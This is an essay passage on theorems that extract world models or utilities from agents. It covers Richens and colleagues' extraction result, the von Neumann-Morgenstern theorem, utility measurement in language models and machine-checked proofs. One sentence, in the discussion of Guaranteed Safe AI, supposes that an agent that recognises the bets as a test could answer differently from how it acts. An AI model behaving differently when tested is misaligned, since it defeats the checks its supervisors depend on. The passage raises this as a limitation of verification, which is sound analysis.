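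A more serious difficulty is that the premise compares the agent with the best possible agent. Suppose testers find that the robot succeeds 54% of the time when k is 24. That is close to the best possible rate if the door opens half the time (55.6%), but far below it if the door opens 60% of the time (about 94%). To judge the robot, the testers have to know how often the door opens, which is what they were supposed to learn from the theorem.

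Testers could estimate the door's probability of opening by watching the agent push it. A single run at this goal involves 50 pushes, and the proportion of openings in 50 pushes typically differs from the true probability by about 0.07. This typical error is roughly the size of the error bound that the theorem guarantees. So testers who check the premise on the goals used in the proof will have measured the transition probabilities along the way, and the theorem adds little to what they know about the door. They can learn from it that the agent's choices also encode those probabilities.

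The theorem is more useful when the evidence for its premise comes from elsewhere, such as a long record of success at ordinary tasks. But then we need a reason to think that success at ordinary tasks carries over to strange bets about doors. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) makes the dependence on the premise explicit, since extracting the model requires both the agent's policy and the knowledge that the agent performs well. An agent that has learned to maximise only one kind of reward may do very well at it while containing only part of the information about its world.

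### Checking the extracted model directly

Instead of relying on the premise, someone can run the extraction procedure on any agent, competent or not, and check whether the resulting model is any good.

Some bad models are easy to spot because their probabilities for the possible results of an action don't add up to 1. For example, an agent that always chose "more than k" would give every transition an estimated probability of 0.99. In a world with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible results of one action would then add up to 19.8. A model whose probabilities do add up to 1 is at least coherent, but it can still be wrong.

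Testers have to compare the extracted model with the world to find out whether it is accurate. If the model gives the door a 0.5 chance of opening, they can push the door 1,000 times and measure the true figure to within about 0.03, with 95% confidence. They can accept the result without relying on the theorem or its premise about every goal. But this check is also a test, so it gives only limited evidence about untested transitions or how the same door will behave next winter.

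Lu and colleagues turn this into a formal procedure. They examine one transition at a time, using only goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition. For a certified transition, the error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With n = 50, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, this is about 0.044. The approach suits agents that model some parts of their environment well and others badly, as presumably all real agents do. But the algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, and issues a certificate only if that value falls in the range implied by the agent's choices. It can therefore only confirm that an agent's behaviour fits a transition probability people already know.

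Richens and colleagues hope to use extraction where people don't know the facts. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal requires a mathematical model of the world, and they suggest getting one from a capable agent that understands its surroundings better than its supervisors do. This is attractive because it would make capable agents easier to check instead of harder. Supervisors could test the predictions they can and, if those held up, put some trust in the rest. How much trust is justified depends on whether the testable predictions are representative. An agent that recognised the bets as a test could also answer them differently from the way it acts, and correct answers to the testable ones wouldn't rule that out.

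An extracted model might also describe what the agent acts on rather than what is true. Richens and colleagues show that if the premise is changed so that the agent does nearly as well as possible *by its own model*, the same procedure returns that model, including its mistakes. That could be more useful for predicting the agent, but the new premise already assumes that the agent has a model. Richens and colleagues see a similar risk of circularity in some interpretability research, where researchers edit an agent's internal representation of the world and look for a matching change in its actions.

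### Preferences and the utility theorem

A much older theorem draws a conclusion about what an agent wants. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries, such as a 30% chance of a holiday and a 70% chance of nothing. They set four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
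- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both cases, and likewise for other percentages.

An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the lottery with the highest average utility. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, published a machine-checked proof of this theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, did the same in Lean, including the result that the utility function is essentially unique. These proofs leave almost no doubt about the logic. Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof of Richens and colleagues' theorem, but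 its premise is much more open to doubt than its logic.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in language models by asking them to choose between outcomes. They found that the choices increasingly fitted a consistent utility function as models became more capable, and concluded that value systems were emerging that nobody had deliberately designed. According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), they used Thurstonian models. In a model of this kind, the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing A over B is

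Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, A wins about 84% of the time.

Suppose a language model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. One such cycle makes the exact theorem inapplicable, however orderly the model's other preferences are. It also proves that no exact utility function exists, because the four conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The theorem doesn't cover whether some utility function is nearly right.

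The problem remains even when random variation is allowed for. If the language model makes each of the three choices in the cycle 60% of the time, any Thurstonian model must predict 50% or less for at least one of them, so that prediction will be off by at least 10 percentage points. Testers have to repeat the questions often enough to know that a cycle is real, because a language model that answers partly at random will sometimes produce one by chance.

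Richens and colleagues deliberately avoid conditions like these because current agents don't satisfy them. They also object that such theorems reveal little about what an agent has learned, because one can fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. The same objection applies to a good statistical fit. If a language model chose between every pair of options at random with equal probability, a Thurstonian model with equal utilities would match its choice probabilities perfectly, but this wouldn't be evidence that the language model had values. Stronger evidence would require choices that are decisive as well as consistent, and that stay the same when testers reword the questions or give the model a task where it has to act on its preferences.

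### What an approximate theorem has to prove

An approximate theorem has to limit how far the best utility function can be from the measured preferences, given a limit on how badly those preferences break the conditions. This is easy to do if there are no lotteries and testers can measure how strong each preference is. Write d(A, B) for the amount an agent would pay to have A instead of B, so that d(B, A) = −d(A, B). Suppose that for any three options

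|d(A, B) + d(B, C) + d(C, A)| ≤ ε.

With perfectly consistent preferences, ε would be 0. Now pick any option R for comparison, and define the utility of each option X as u(X) = d(X, R). Then

d(A, B) − (u(A) − u(B)) = d(A, B) + d(B, R) + d(R, A),

and the right-hand side is a sum around three options, so it lies between −ε and ε. Every measured preference is therefore within ε of the difference in utility. For example, suppose an agent would pay $5 to have A instead of B, $3 to have B instead of C, but only $7 to have A instead of C. The sum is 5 + 3 − 7 = 1. Using C for comparison gives utilities of 7, 3 and 0, which predict a payment of $4 for A over B, and the error is $1.

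This small theorem allows cycles as long as the preferences in them are weak. A full approximate version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would also have to allow violations of independence and show that the resulting errors stay small when lotteries are combined. It would have to deal with continuity too, which no finite set of choices can refute, because an agent that turns down a 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% chance of A might still accept a higher one.

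### Probably true and nearly true

The braking engineers are 95% sure of premise A, that the network misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000. If they are right, the premise is exactly true and the proof applies in full, so their 5% doubt about the premise adds at most 5 percentage points to the doubt about the conclusion. But once testers have confirmed a cycle in a model's preferences, the premise "this model's preferences are transitive" is certainly false, even if it is very nearly true. The doubt about it is 100%, so adding up doubts guarantees nothing about the conclusion, and a proof checker has no rule for premises that are nearly true.

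The remedy is to include the tolerance in the theorem's premise. The premise "No three preferences are inconsistent by more than $1" may be exactly true, and tests can show that it is probably true. The engineers in the crosswind example did the same when they assumed a sensor error of at most 0.25 metres instead of a perfect sensor.

Richens and colleagues' theorem already tolerates suboptimal agents, but it needs the same δ for every goal, and their own agents showed how easily one hopeless goal can make that premise useless. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces it with a limit on the agent's *average* shortfall over a specified family of bets. Testers could estimate an average by drawing bets at random, although they would still need to know the best possible result for each. If the average shortfall is δ̄ and each bet involves n attempts, one version of the bound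 on the average error is

1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄,

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. With 1,000 attempts and a shortfall of 2%, the first two terms come to about 0.085.

The weaker premise gives a weaker conclusion. In a world with 2,000 transitions, being completely wrong about one of them would raise an agent's average error by only 0.0005, so someone who cares about one dangerous transition needs a theorem about that transition.

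The assumption that the agent never chooses at random is also false for most language models as people use them. Cifuentes proves a version without it, though for the robot at the door the bound on the error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12. That version requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the world. A premise can therefore be fairly close to the truth but not close enough for the theorem to apply, and only a proof can show how close it must be.

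Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. The goals in the proof still refer to the true state, so an agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had.

### Machine-checked proofs about simplified models

Researchers also prove theorems about simplified versions of learning. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, which are easier to analyse than neural networks but can still compute some functions that are very hard to learn. Training reduces a network's error through small changes, and one worry is that it will stop at a point where no small change helps, even though a lower error is possible. They prove that under certain conditions there are no such points. Training can still be extremely slow, because there may be points where small changes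 barely affect the error.

AI models wrote Lean proofs of the two main theorems, and Furman and colleagues propose that similar results about simplified models should increasingly come with machine-checked proofs. A separate program confirmed that the proofs used only permitted axioms and that nobody had substituted a weaker statement. It couldn't check whether the formal statements matched those in the paper, so the researchers reviewed them themselves. This work revealed no major errors but exposed a gap in one argument, which failed when the function to be learned was zero everywhere.

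*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) is another example, closer to the subject of world models. It is about when a particular training method recovers the structure of its environment, and Lean has checked all five of its theoretical results. The proofs take as axioms some standard mathematics that wasn't yet available in a usable form in Lean's library, with references to where it has been proved. Readers can look up these axioms, unlike the assumption that a simplified model resembles a real network.

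Furman and colleagues' theorem assumes, for example, that some setting of the weights reproduces the target function exactly. This is probably at best nearly true for a network that learns from photographs. They show that bad local minima can return when the theorem's assumptions are dropped, and they suspect, but haven't proved, that several of the assumptions could be weakened considerably. They write that whether the assumptions capture anything of interest about learning "remains an empirical question". Answering it would require training real networks and checking whether they get stuck where the theorem implies they shouldn't.
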